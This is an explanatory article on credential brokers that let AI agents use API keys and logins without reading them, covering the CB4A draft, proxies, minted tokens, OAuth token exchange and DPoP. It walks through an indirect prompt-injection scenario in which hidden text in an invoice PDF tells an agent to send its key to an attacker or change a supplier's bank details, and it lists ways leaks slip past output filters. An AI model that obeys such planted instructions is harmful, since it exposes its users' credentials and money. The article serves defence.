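# Credential brokers for AI agents: how an agent can use a login or API key it cannot read

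## Why is it risky to give an AI agent a password or an API key?

A credential broker is trusted software that holds the passwords, keys and signed-in sessions an AI agent needs, and lets the agent use them in limited ways without reading them. Brokers are useful because agents read a lot of text written by strangers, such as web pages, emails, documents and error messages. A sentence planted in that text can change what an agent does next, and an agent that can read its own password can send it to whoever planted the sentence.

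### How an agent reaches a service

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it act. The usual parts of an agent are one or more models, a memory, a set of tools, and an outside environment that the tools can read or change (Kim, Liu and colleagues, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, 2026). The software sends the model its context, which is all the text and images the model has to work from: the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and whatever the tools have returned so far. The model replies with an answer or with a tool call, such as a command to run or a page to fetch. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and queries the model again. This can repeat many times before the user looks at anything.

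Some agents reach a service through its API (application programming interface), which lets programs use the service. Code running in the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment, sends a web request with proof that it is authorized. Other agents operate a browser much as a person would. The model receives the page's text or a screenshot and replies with clicks and keystrokes, and the browser automatically attaches proof of login to each request.

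Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI agent to match suppliers' invoices against a company's accounts. The person who set up the agent stored the accounting service's API key in an environment variable called LEDGER_KEY. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts, and the program normally passes it on to any other program it launches. The agent writes short scripts that read LEDGER_KEY and include it in their requests to retrieve the accounts. Developers have set up ordinary programs this way for years.

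### Credentials that work for anyone

LEDGER_KEY is a credential, which is anything that proves the right to use a service. Agents commonly need one of five kinds.

| Credential | What it is | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Password | A secret that a person types to log in | The owner changes it |
| API key | A fixed string that a service issues to a program | The owner deletes or replaces it |
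| Access token | A string that stands for a particular set of permissions and a period of time | It expires |
| Refresh token | A string that a program exchanges for new access tokens | It expires, or the service cancels it |
| Session cookie | A value that a website stores in the browser after login and accepts afterwards in place of the password | The user logs out, or the session times out |

Pasting a password into an AI agent's chat window brings back the problems that access tokens were introduced to solve. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard for letting one application use an account held at another service, describes these problems. An application that received a user's password had to store it, typically in readable form. It got far more access to the account than it needed, and the user couldn't limit how long that access lasted. The user could revoke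 one application's access only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. Under OAuth, a photo-printing company instead receives a token that lets it fetch the user's photos without learning the password.

A thief can use a stolen session cookie in place of the user's login at the site that issued it. As Barth explains in *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (2011), the cookie often contains only a random identifier, which the server uses to look up the session in its own records. Such a cookie can therefore give a thief access even though the string itself reveals nothing about the user.

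Most of these credentials work for anyone who has them. Jones and Hardt (2012), in a companion standard also titled *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any possessor can use in any way that any other possessor can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. In a web request, the token takes up one line, made up of the word "Authorization", the word "Bearer", and the token string. Passwords, ordinary API keys and ordinary session cookies are bearer credentials in the same sense. The accounting service cannot tell from LEDGER_KEY whether the bookkeeper's script or someone on another continent sent it.

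Making tokens expire protects them less than it seems to. The sample server reply in Jones and Hardt contains an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a refresh token. A thief who steals only the access token has an hour to use it, but one who steals both may be able to get new access tokens after that, unless the server also checks which application is asking. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, warns that both kinds of token could remain valid long after the login session has ended and the user has left.

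### Why a script can hold the key and an agent can't

Suppose the bookkeeper used a conventional program instead of the agent. A programmer would have set its steps in advance: open the invoice, extract the amount, and send the key only to the accounting service. If an invoice contained the words "send your key to this address", the program would save them as text in a notes field. Kim and colleagues write that traditional software follows largely fixed steps, while an agent can choose its steps based on the task and the input. The invoice is part of that input, so its text can influence what the agent does.

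Conventional programs sometimes treat data as commands. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and a badly written website runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison misleads people because SQL injection has a reliable fix. Programmers can send the field's contents separately from the command, and the database will then treat them as a value even if they contain commands. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one run of text and predicts what comes next.

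Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that causes the agent to follow an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call it indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the system will find it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Developers train models to rank instructions above data, and they also mark off untrusted passages and scan for known attacks. These measures can make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it very possible that nothing will ever prevent prompt injection completely. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 benchmark by Liu and colleagues that tested ten defences and found none of them robust.

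The harm an injection can do depends on the tools and data the model can access. Qi, Li and colleagues note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) that the same attack that makes a chatbot write something misleading can make a tool-using agent run code or send data out. Agents often have access to data worth stealing. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes agents in production whose API keys and database passwords appear in the same context window as web pages and emails.

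### One invoice, five stages

Kenney and colleagues divide the exposure of a credential into five stages, all of which the bookkeeper's agent can go through in an afternoon: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence.

Introduction happens when a reusable secret reaches a place the agent can access. The places Kenney and colleagues list are user messages, prompt templates, source files, notebooks, tool definitions and configuration files. Environment variables also belong on this list, because any code the agent runs can read them, including any add-on it runs in the same environment. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the older term "ambient authority" to describe how an add-on inherits all of its host program's permissions without anyone granting it each credential separately.

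A secret propagates when it is copied to new places. At first LEDGER_KEY exists only in the sandbox, outside the model's context. Then a request to the accounting service fails, the agent writes a script to find out why, and the script prints the whole request, including the key. Agent software commonly feeds printed output back to the model, which is why debugging lines were the most common source of leaks that Chen and colleagues found. Once the key is in the context, it can be copied into the conversation history, the logs, the agent's long-term memory and any code the model writes later. Conventional applications also have logs, but they keep a secret to a few trusted processes, whereas an agent adds many more places designed to retain text.

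The trigger can be a supplier's invoice that arrives as a PDF with a paragraph in white type on a white page. According to the hidden paragraph, the accounting system has moved, and the agent must confirm its access by sending the value of LEDGER_KEY to a web address, which belongs to the attacker. If the injection succeeds, the model replies with a command that sends the key. The command can refer to LEDGER_KEY by name and leave the sandbox to fill in the value, so the key can leak without entering the model's context, and a filter that searches the model's output for the key finds only the variable's name. When the key does pass through the model, filters have other weaknesses. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* lists encodings, paraphrase, substituted characters and slow leaks spread over several turns. A key can also leak without an attacker. Kenney and colleagues count ordinary model error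 among the causes, and an agent trying to be helpful might paste a failed request that contains the key into a support ticket.

The invoice is made up, but Anthropic found the same weakness in an early version of its hosted agent service. Its engineering article *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that this version ran code written by its model, Claude, in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own ...". An attacker with those credentials could have started new, unrestricted sessions and delegated work to them.

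In the execution stage, the attacker uses the credential by sending LEDGER_KEY to the accounting service from another machine. The service does whatever the key permits, such as returning invoices, deleting records or changing a supplier's bank details. The damage depends on the key's scope, which is the set of actions and resources it covers. The last stage is persistence. After the agent shuts down for the day, the key keeps working for the attacker until it expires or somebody notices the theft and cancels it.

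An agent can process the same invoice without ever receiving the key. It sends its request without a key, or names the connection it wants to use, and a broker outside the sandbox adds the key before the request reaches the accounting service. Kenney and colleagues call introduction and propagation "eliminable by construction" under such an arrangement, because a secret the agent never receives cannot spread from it. The key has to stay out of everything the agent's code can read, as well as the model's context. Otherwise, the command that refers to LEDGER_KEY by name still works.

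The trigger remains because the white paragraph is still in the PDF and the model may still follow it, but the command now sends an empty value. A cleverer attacker would write a different paragraph, asking the agent to change the supplier's bank details in the accounts. The agent would make the request, the broker would add the key, and the service would receive a valid instruction from a valid customer. The execution stage would go ahead without the attacker stealing the key. Persistence is reduced because this attacker has no copy of the key to reuse, but a key with no expiry date is still stored in the broker and would be just as useful to anyone who got it some other way.

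Kenney and colleagues gave threats rough scores from 1 to 25, before and after a vault holds the secrets. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt drops from 25 to 4. Indirect prompt injection drops from 25 to 12, and a connection with too many permissions drops only from 20 to 15. The scores are judgments by staff of the company that makes the vault, so they are weak evidence of how much the risk falls. The ranking of the reductions is still credible, because moving a key into a vault doesn't limit what the key can do.

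### The confused deputy and least privilege

The altered bank details are an instance of a problem much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

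The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the user's behalf. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler getting authority from both its installers and its user, with no way to keep the two apart. He proposed using capabilities, references that each identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the output file, and its code would specify which one to use for each write.

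That remedy carries over only in part. The bookkeeper's agent also acts on authority from one party and words from another, but no line of code in a model marks which sentence in its context led to a given tool call. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and emphasizes safeguards in ordinary code that constrain the system whatever the model produces. The article endorses a rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's material. This would severely restrict the bookkeeper's agent. While reading a supplier's invoice, it could do only what the supplier could do, so it couldn't change the accounts, and someone or something else would have to make the changes.

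A milder rule is least privilege: every program should run with the fewest permissions its job requires. Kenney and colleagues trace it to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. They trace complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access to every object, to the same paper. An agent that matches invoices needs to read them and mark them as matched, but it doesn't need to edit bank details. If its key doesn't allow those edits, the second white paragraph fails even if the agent tries to follow it.

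Anthropic is wary of relying on narrow permissions because doing so assumes there are things a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable. Its engineers therefore made the tokens unreachable from the sandbox. This concern is a good reason to keep even a narrow key out of environment variables. A key held in the broker still needs narrow permissions, though, because an attacker who manipulates the agent can use the key through it.

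### Three aims

Protecting a key can mean preventing the agent from reading it, limiting what it allows, or limiting how long it works, and a system can achieve one of these without the others. Whether the agent can read the key depends on where the key is stored. Limiting what the key allows requires either an accounting service that offers keys with fewer permissions or a checkpoint between the agent and the service that refuses some requests. Limiting how long the key works requires an expiry time and a way to cancel it early.

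Suppose an attacker sends an invoice containing instructions that the agent follows. If the agent can read the company's accounting key from LEDGER_KEY, the attacker can obtain the key and download the accounts, even if the key is read-only and expires after ten minutes. A broker would keep the key from the attacker, but if the key has full access and never expires, the attacker could still use the agent to redirect one payment this week and another next month. Making the key expire after ten minutes would protect next month's payment but not this week's, because ten minutes is enough time to redirect a payment.

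## What does a credential broker do, and who ends up holding the credential?

A broker has to decide whether an agent may use a service, find the right credential, and get it to that service. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes a design for this in enough detail to follow one request from start to finish. Kenneth Hartman, an instructor at the security training organization SANS Institute, published it in March 2026 as an Internet-Draft. People use Internet-Drafts to propose documents to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards.

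CB4A is one person's proposal and has no official standing. In August 2026 the IETF's status page still listed Hartman's draft as an individual submission, with a single version dated 29 March. The draft was due to expire on 30 September 2026. That date has passed, and no second version seems to have appeared. Hartman counts more than 20 individual submissions on agent identity and authorization in a SANS article, *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*. Sweeney added another in July, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026). CB4A is still worth following closely, because Hartman states the reasons for each choice and companies that sell brokers have publicly disputed some of them.

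### A request to post in one Slack channel

In Hartman's example, an agent requests permission for 60 seconds to post a weekly summary in #engineering, a Slack channel. The agent first fills in a form called a Task Request Envelope, which names the service, action, channel, scope and duration. The envelope also contains a request number, a timestamp, a reference to the user's original instruction and a short justification, "Post weekly standup summary". The agent signs the envelope, so any later change would invalidate the signature.

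To sign anything, the agent needs an identity that the broker recognizes. CB4A uses workload identity, because giving the agent a password for the broker would recreate the problem the broker is there to solve. Software inspects the running program and the machine it runs on, then issues the program a certificate. Hartman takes workload identity from an existing standard, SPIFFE, and its companion software, SPIRE. The certificate names both the user and the session and lasts an hour by default, after which the agent has to pass the inspection again.

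According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, standards groups mostly treat agents as running programs, not as users. A certificate that identifies a running program shows which program sent a request, but not whose idea the request was. The agent's signature is just as valid when it is following instructions an attacker planted in a web page.

The envelope goes to the policy decision point, or policy service, which checks the certificate. It compares the requested service, action and scope with an administrator's rules, and the request with the agent's past behavior. It can approve the request, narrow its scope, deny it, or pass it to a person if the risk is higher. A weekly summary would presumably qualify for automatic approval, which Hartman expects to take less than 10 milliseconds.

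The policy service then signs its approval and sends it to the credential delivery point, or delivery service, which accepts only signed approvals. The delivery service is the only component that can open the vault, the encrypted store of long-lived credentials. Normally it reads the stored credential, uses it to obtain a short-lived token from the target, wipes its copy from memory and gives the token to the agent. The agent calls the target directly until the token expires.

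Slack doesn't fit this sequence, even though it is Hartman's example. According to Slack's *Using token rotation*, a Slack access token never expires unless the developer turns on rotation, in which case it always lasts 12 hours. Slack also allows only two active tokens at a time under rotation, so a broker couldn't issue a fresh one for every request from a busy group of agents. The sample envelope also has the wrong scope, channels:write. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* lists chat:write as the scope for posting. The caller supplies the channel with each message, so a token with chat:write would also work in any other channel where the app may post.

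Hartman has a fallback for services that can't issue short-lived tokens. The delivery service gives the agent a token that only the broker accepts. The agent sends its message with that token to a proxy run by the broker, and the proxy adds the real Slack token and forwards the message. The 60-second limit now works because the broker enforces it. The proxy can also reject a message addressed to a channel other than #engineering, if someone has written a rule for finding the channel in Slack's request format.

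Each stage adds a log entry that records the agent's identity, a fingerprint of the envelope, the decision and who made it, the scope, the lifetime, and the service and action. A shared number links the entries for one request, so an investigator can match the Slack message to the approval behind it. Neither the policy service nor the delivery service controls the log, and neither can change or delete old entries. A fingerprint also links each entry to the one before, which makes tampering detectable.

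The broker's log is less complete when the agent calls a target directly, because the broker can record that it issued a token but not how the agent used it. Hartman recommends checking the target's logs for activity that doesn't match the broker's records.

### Keeping decisions and secrets apart

Hartman's policy service must never handle a credential, and the delivery service must never make a policy decision. The policy service is more exposed because it reads envelopes written by agents, any of which an attacker may be steering. A crafted value in an envelope might exploit a flaw in the software that evaluates the rules. Hartman's precaution, similar to the fix for SQL injection, is to treat envelope fields as typed data and never paste them into a rule as text. If an attack succeeds anyway, the attacker has broken into a component that holds no credentials and cannot access the vault.

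In the SANS article, Hartman writes that an attacker who breaks into the policy engine gets no credentials, and that one who breaks into the credential store gets no power to approve requests. Both statements are true, but the second offers less protection. An attacker who controls the policy service can sign approvals and, with one working agent identity, could collect short-lived tokens for whatever the broker serves, but couldn't reach the stored credentials. An attacker who controls the delivery service doesn't need approvals, because that service can fetch the stored credentials itself. Hartman rates a compromise of the delivery service as the only critical threat in the draft.

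*Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026), written for Solo.io's proxy product agentgateway, describes a commercial design that goes further. One component stores users' encrypted tokens but has no standing permission to decrypt them, and Amazon's key management service holds the master key. For each request, a separate authorizing service verifies the user's login again and checks a signed note, valid for about 30 seconds, which shows that a live request has come through the gateway. The authorizing service then creates a temporary permission that lets the storage component decrypt that user's token for the one service requested.

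The authorizing service has no database and can't decrypt anything. An attacker who takes over only the storage component can't decrypt the whole store, but can read the tokens for requests in progress, which pass through that component in readable form. An attacker who controls both can work through the store and decrypt everything. Posta acknowledges that the design adds latency, code and another trusted component to protect.

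Other designs don't make this split. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a research gateway that runs apart from the agent's machine and keeps the policies, the users' keys and the brokered secrets together. The agent can't read or rewrite any of them, but one successful break-in at the gateway could expose them all. Hartman's own design loses some of its separation for a home user, who would run every component on one computer. An attacker with administrator access to that computer would control the policy service, the delivery service and the vault at once, so Hartman's claim that the trust model is identical to a large company's is hard to accept.

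Whichever design an organization chooses, the agent must not have direct access to the vault. *AI Identity* reports that HashiCorp Vault, a product for storing secrets, now lets an agent exchange its workload certificate for a Vault token and use the token to retrieve secrets. The agent no longer needs a stored password to open the vault, but it still reads the secrets. CB4A forbids this by requiring that the agent have no network connection to the vault and no permission to read from it.

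### Why the agent's explanation doesn't count

The policy service ignores the justification in the envelope because an agent that has read a malicious page can write a sensible reason for a harmful request. If the policy service considered that reason, the attacker's text could influence the approval decision through the agent. Hartman keeps the justification only so that investigators can reconstruct an incident, and claims that it poses no remaining risk if developers follow the specification.

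That claim is incomplete because people must approve some requests. The approver's screen shows the justification next to the agent's identity, the action and the scope, so a persuasive justification could still sway a tired manager.

The agent also writes the envelope's other fields, which the policy service does use. An attacker who controls the agent's requests can have it request something permitted. The envelope has no field for the text of the Slack message, so the policy service would approve a post in #engineering whether it contained the weekly summary or a link to a fake login page.

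### Refusing access when a part fails

If the policy service goes down, the broker refuses all new requests because it can't check them against the rules. It also refuses them if the log is unavailable, because otherwise an attacker could crash the log and then ask for credentials without leaving a record. Engineers call refusing requests in these cases "failing closed". *aiAuthZ* similarly describes a gateway that logs each decision before it returns an answer and before the tool does anything.

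CB4A makes two partial exceptions. If the service that contacts human approvers fails, only low-risk requests continue. If the identity service fails, no new agent session can start, but agents with valid certificates can keep working until the certificates expire.

Failing closed also stops people's work, and they may respond by building a way around the broker. Hartman lists this as a threat and provides an official emergency procedure to make such workarounds less tempting. Two people must authorize the access together. The procedure skips the policy service but still writes to the log, ends after 30 minutes by default, and requires a review afterwards.

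An agent that already holds a token from the target can keep using it until it expires, even if the broker refuses further requests or shuts down. If the agent reaches the target through a proxy instead, a refusal or shutdown makes its next request fail.

### Three ways to deliver access

Hartman describes three models for getting a credential to the target. In the proxy model, the broker makes the call on the agent's behalf, as in the Slack example. In the minting model, the broker uses the stored credential to obtain a short-lived token, which it gives to the agent. In the third model, the agent receives the stored credential itself, which is scheduled to be revoked when the task ends.

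| | Proxy | Minted token | Stored credential handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A token that only the broker accepts | A short-lived token that the target accepts | The long-lived credential |
| Added delay | An extra network hop on every call | One exchange with the broker per token | None on the calls themselves |
| Compatible services | Any, if the proxy understands the service's request format | Those that issue short-lived tokens | Any |
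| Damage after a theft | Minimal, because the real credential is elsewhere | Whatever the token's scope allows until it expires | Whatever the credential allows until revocation succeeds |

Hartman discourages handing over the stored credential and accepts it only for older services with no alternative. If the scheduled revocation fails, the credential stays valid indefinitely. Handing over LEDGER_KEY to the bookkeeper's agent would be awkward even when revocation works, because the broker would have to cancel and replace the key after each batch of invoices. It could do so only if the accounting service lets software manage its keys. The proxy also works with services that offer only long-lived keys, so handing one over makes sense only where a proxy is impractical.

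In practice, the choice is usually between the proxy and minting. Hartman recommends minting wherever the target supports it, because the agent calls the target directly, so the broker doesn't have to carry all the traffic, and because the large cloud providers already issue tokens this way on a massive scale. A proxy adds a hop to every call, can become a bottleneck and is a single point of failure. Someone also has to add support for each service's request and response format.

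### Is a minted token safe enough?

In the first part of the agentgateway series, Posta calls this order of preference backward for most enterprises, because a minted token is still a reusable secret inside a system that an attacker can manipulate, even if it works for less time. Hartman's main defense is to tie each token to a private key, using a method called DPoP, so that a stolen token doesn't work without the key. Posta replies that the target has to check for the key, and that there is no such check for GitHub personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and the great majority of tokens for online business software.

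Many services can't issue the required token on demand. Posta's example is a user's own GitHub token, which GitHub issues only after the user consents in a browser. A company's login system can't produce that token itself, so the broker has to obtain it once and store it. Hartman correctly lists GitHub among the platforms that do issue tokens on demand, but is referring to tokens that represent an installed app rather than a person.

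WorkOS's *Keeping credentials out of an AI agent's context with Relay* (2026) agrees with Posta and adds that a minted token sits in the same context window as text written by strangers. This overstates the problem, because the agent's software can keep the token in the sandbox and out of the model's context. However, a thief could still steal it from the sandbox, as with LEDGER_KEY.

These companies have products to sell. Posta writes for a proxy product, and WorkOS launched its own proxy, Relay, in August 2026. 1Password, a password-manager company, promotes a minting broker, which gives the agent a short-lived token for one task and never a refresh token. The services' own documentation is a better guide to what minting can achieve.

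Hartman describes minted tokens as lasting seconds to minutes. In the SANS article, an agent gets a 60-second token to read performance metrics from AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, but AWS sets a minimum of 15 minutes for temporary credentials of this type. A GitHub app's installation token lasts one hour. These longer lifetimes matter because an attacker's script can use either credential within seconds.

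Minting is better at limiting scope. AWS lets the broker attach a policy that reduces what a temporary credential can do, and GitHub lets it restrict a token to chosen repositories and permissions. A token that can only read one repository for an hour is far less useful to a thief than a permanent key to all of them.

Hartman also argues that an attacker who compromises the agent while it holds the metrics token can't reach its database, Jira or Slack accounts, because the credentials for those don't exist yet. This is true if the attacker has only copied the token. But an attacker who still controls the agent can have it request the other credentials, and the policy service may well approve, because the agent normally uses all four services.

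The proxy has drawbacks, but it is unclear how large they are. Hartman gives no measurements, and WorkOS says it has not published latency figures for Relay. For a single Slack message, minting would save little time even if Slack supported it, because the agent would have to wait for the broker to obtain a token before sending anything. Minting saves more time when an agent makes hundreds of calls with one token. WorkOS, which offers both methods, similarly recommends access tokens for trusted infrastructure and long-running data transfers, and the proxy for agents and sandboxes.

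Minting doesn't remove the single point of failure either, although Hartman's comparison lists it as having none. The broker can't issue tokens while its policy service, vault or log is down. If tokens last 60 seconds, every agent loses access within about a minute of an outage. Longer-lived tokens would let agents keep working during an outage, but they would also give a thief more time to use a stolen token.

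The draft contradicts itself on who holds the credential. Its overview says that "the agent never holds real credentials", but its list of minting's weaknesses says that the agent "holds a real (if temporary) credential in memory". The target accepts a minted token as it would any other credential, so only the proxy satisfies the overview's claim. The abstract says only that agents never hold real *long-lived* credentials, which is true of minting but not of handing over the stored credential.

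Hartman's own security rules bring the draft closer to its critics' position. They require that any short-lived token in an agent's memory be tied to a private key. When a target can't check for the key, the broker's proxy checks it and then adds the real credential. If Posta is right that most services can't check, most requests would go through the proxy even under Hartman's rules. But the smallest setup that Hartman counts as complete includes minting without the key check or the proxy, so anyone who stopped there would be giving agents ordinary bearer tokens.

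The proxy is therefore the safer default for an agent that reads text from strangers. Minting tokens is reasonable when the target can issue them with narrow permissions and the agent makes too many calls to send through a proxy.

Even with a proxy, the agent must hold something that proves to the broker that it may make the call. In CB4A, this is a short-lived token tied to the agent's session. A program that calls Relay needs a WorkOS API key, which authenticates every WorkOS call for the customer's environment. The caller names the user it is acting for in each request, so someone who stole the key could apparently act for other users. WorkOS advises customers to add the key when the request is made and to keep it out of any code or prompt the agent can see.

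## How is access tied to one target and one holder?

An agent that uses a broker still holds something a thief can copy, either a minted token that the target accepts or a pass that only the broker's proxy accepts. Suppose the bookkeeper's company has replaced LEDGER_KEY with a minted token, and the agent pastes that token into a support ticket. What a reader of the ticket can do with it depends on its scope, its audience (the services that should accept it), and whether it works for anyone except its original holder. A broker can also prevent some leaks by limiting the hosts to which it sends a credential.

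| Restriction | Who enforces it | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The service that receives the credential | A thief with a read-only token can't change bank details | The thief can still read the invoices |
| Audience | Each service that receives the credential | A dishonest service can't reuse a token it received at a different service | A thief can use the token at the intended service |
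| Destination host | The broker or proxy that sends the credential | An injected instruction can't make the broker send the credential to an attacker's server | A copy that leaks some other way still works |
| Holder | The service, or a proxy in front of it | Someone with only a copy of the token can't use it | An attacker can still act through the agent |

Destination rules and audiences both restrict where a credential can be used, but the sender enforces a destination rule and the recipient enforces an audience. With a destination rule, a proxy adds the accounting key only to requests for the accounting host. With an audience, the payroll service rejects an accounting token if someone presents it there. An audience helps only if the token contains one and the recipient checks it, while a destination rule can protect even an old API key that works for anyone who has it.

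### Limiting a token to one service

In OAuth, the authorization server that issues a token can limit it to one service only if the server knows where the application will use the token. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines a request parameter for this, called `resource`, which usually contains the service's web address. Scopes don't identify the service well because they typically describe what an application may do and not where. For example, the scope `channels:write` doesn't identify Slack or any other service.

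In one example, a user gives an application access to a calendar and an address book on separate services. The application requests an access token for the calendar and receives one with the calendar's address as its audience. When it needs the address book, it uses its refresh token to get a second access token. A dishonest calendar service can't use the first token to read the address book. The refresh token still covers both services, though, so a broker should keep it in the vault and give the agent only the narrower access tokens.

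An application may request one token for both services, but Campbell and colleagues discourage this because either service could then use the token at the other. The request also applies every scope at every service. Suppose an agent wants to read the accounts and delete old files from an archive. If it requests one token with the scopes `read` and `delete` for both services, it is also asking for permission to delete the accounts.

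When many companies share one host, a token for the whole host could work on another company's data. The token's target address should therefore include the part of the path that identifies the company.

An application that asks for a token restricted to one target may not get one. Campbell and colleagues recommend that the authorization server restrict the token, but they don't require it, and a server can ignore the parameter and issue an unrestricted token. The server's standard reply includes the token's lifetime and scope but has no field for its audience.

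### Identifying the user and the agent

A broker may start with a token that represents the user and allows far more than the agent needs. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how to trade it for a narrower one. The broker sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person the agent is working for. It can add an actor token, which represents the agent, and specify the target and scope it wants. For the bookkeeper's agent, the new token might contain these values:

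```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "bookkeeper@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "https://ledger.example.com",
  "scope": "invoices:read invoices:match",
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Qm7xV...T2c" }
}
```

This is the content of a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of named values, called claims, that the issuer signs. Anyone can read an unencrypted JWT, but changing a claim invalidates the signature. `iss` is the authorization server, `sub` is the user, and `act` is the agent acting for that user. The token is for the accounting service (`aud`) and allows the agent to read invoices and mark them as matched (`scope`). It expires at 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026 (`exp`, in seconds since the start of 1970). The `cnf` (confirmation) claim identifies a key that the holder must have. DPoP uses this claim, which doesn't come from token exchange,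 to tie the token to that key.

If the broker leaves out the actor token, the new token identifies only the bookkeeper, and the accounting service can't tell the agent's changes from the bookkeeper's own. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and use the term delegation when the token identifies both parties. Sending an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorization server decides whether to identify the agent in the new token. The server can also check whether the agent may act for the bookkeeper. In one example, the subject token has a `may_act` claim that identifies the permitted actor, which the server can compare with the actor token.

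Suppose the invoice agent passes part of its work to a second agent. The next token can nest one `act` claim inside another, with the current agent outermost. Jones and colleagues require services to ignore the earlier agents when deciding whether to allow a request. An auditor could see that a request passed through an agent the company doesn't trust, but a service that follows the standard wouldn't block it for that. McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token, or to indicate what type of entity it is.

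Token exchange can make a theft worse if the authorization server doesn't check who is asking, because anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for others. Even when the server does check, the new token may be an ordinary bearer token, like the one in the main example from Jones and colleagues, which lasts one minute. The `act` claim identifies invoice-agent as the actor, but it doesn't prove that invoice-agent sent the request.

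### Tying a token to a key

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines a method that makes the sender prove it has a particular key.

The agent's software creates a key pair. It signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. When the software requests a token, it attaches a signed proof that contains the public key. The authorization server checks the signature and computes a SHA-256 hash of the public key. This hash, called the key's thumbprint, is a short string that in practice no other key will produce. The server puts the thumbprint in the token, as the `jkt` value inside `cnf`, and returns the token.

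The software then signs a new proof for every request it makes with the token. To mark invoice 1042 as matched, it would send the token along with a proof containing the public key and five other values:

| Value | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Method (`htm`) | POST | Reusing the proof for another type of request |
| Address (`htu`) | https://ledger.example.com/invoices/1042/match | Reusing it at another address |
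| Time (`iat`) | 1796461260 | Reusing it much later |
| Unique identifier (`jti`) | 7f3K-pQ2 | Using it twice |
| Token hash (`ath`) | The SHA-256 hash of the access token | Using it with a different token |

The accounting service compares the method and address with the request it received, and checks that the proof is recent. It also makes three checks that connect the proof, the key and the token:

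```
verify(proof signature, public key in proof)  succeeds
SHA-256(public key in proof)                  = thumbprint in token
SHA-256(token received)                       = token hash in proof
```

A thief who copies the token from the support ticket can't sign a new proof for it without the private key. The thief could create another key pair and sign with that, but the new public key's thumbprint wouldn't match the one in the token. Changing the thumbprint in the token would invalidate the authorization server's signature.

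A thief who copies a proof along with the token can use them only for requests with the same method and address, and only until the proof is too old. Fett and colleagues prefer that services accept each proof for only seconds or minutes. A service can also remember each proof's unique identifier and reject repeats, but this may be impractical when several servers handle its requests without sharing records.

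DPoP also stops a dishonest service from reusing a token elsewhere. If the calendar service sends a token and its proof to the address book, the request fails because the URL in the proof doesn't match the address book's. Fett and colleagues consider this more robust than restricting a token's audience (the services meant to accept it), which they say has been too cumbersome for many organizations.

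However, the proof's signature does not cover the request's body, most of its headers, or anything after a question mark in the address. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details, the new account number will probably be in the body, so someone who obtained the token and an unused proof could substitute another number. Fett and colleagues left these parts out to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to prevent tampering.

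### When the key doesn't protect the token

Hartman acknowledges that DPoP fails if a thief takes both the token and the private key. In CB4A the agent generates the key pair, so malware or any other code that can read the token in the sandbox can probably read the key too, unless the key is in protected storage. DPoP is still useful there because the token can leak without the key. The software sends the token with every request, so the token can end up in a log or a support ticket, but the private key never has to leave the machine.

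Secure hardware can sign with a private key without releasing it, so malware can't copy the key. But while the agent is online, malware can request signed proofs and send them to an attacker's computer. It can also request proofs with future dates and save them. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a work computer and later uses them on another machine to bypass the bank's audit controls.

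To prevent this, a service can issue an unpredictable value, called a nonce, and require it in later proofs, so nobody can prepare those proofs before the service issues it. Even without nonces, premade proofs stop working when the access token expires, because each contains that token's hash.

DPoP also depends on the service checking the proofs. Fett and colleagues expect a service that doesn't support DPoP to accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. A service that supports both methods must reject a DPoP token that arrives as a bearer token, or a thief could leave out the proof. The authorization server may issue an ordinary bearer token even though the software asked for DPoP. The server includes the token type in its reply, so the broker can check the type and discard a bearer token.

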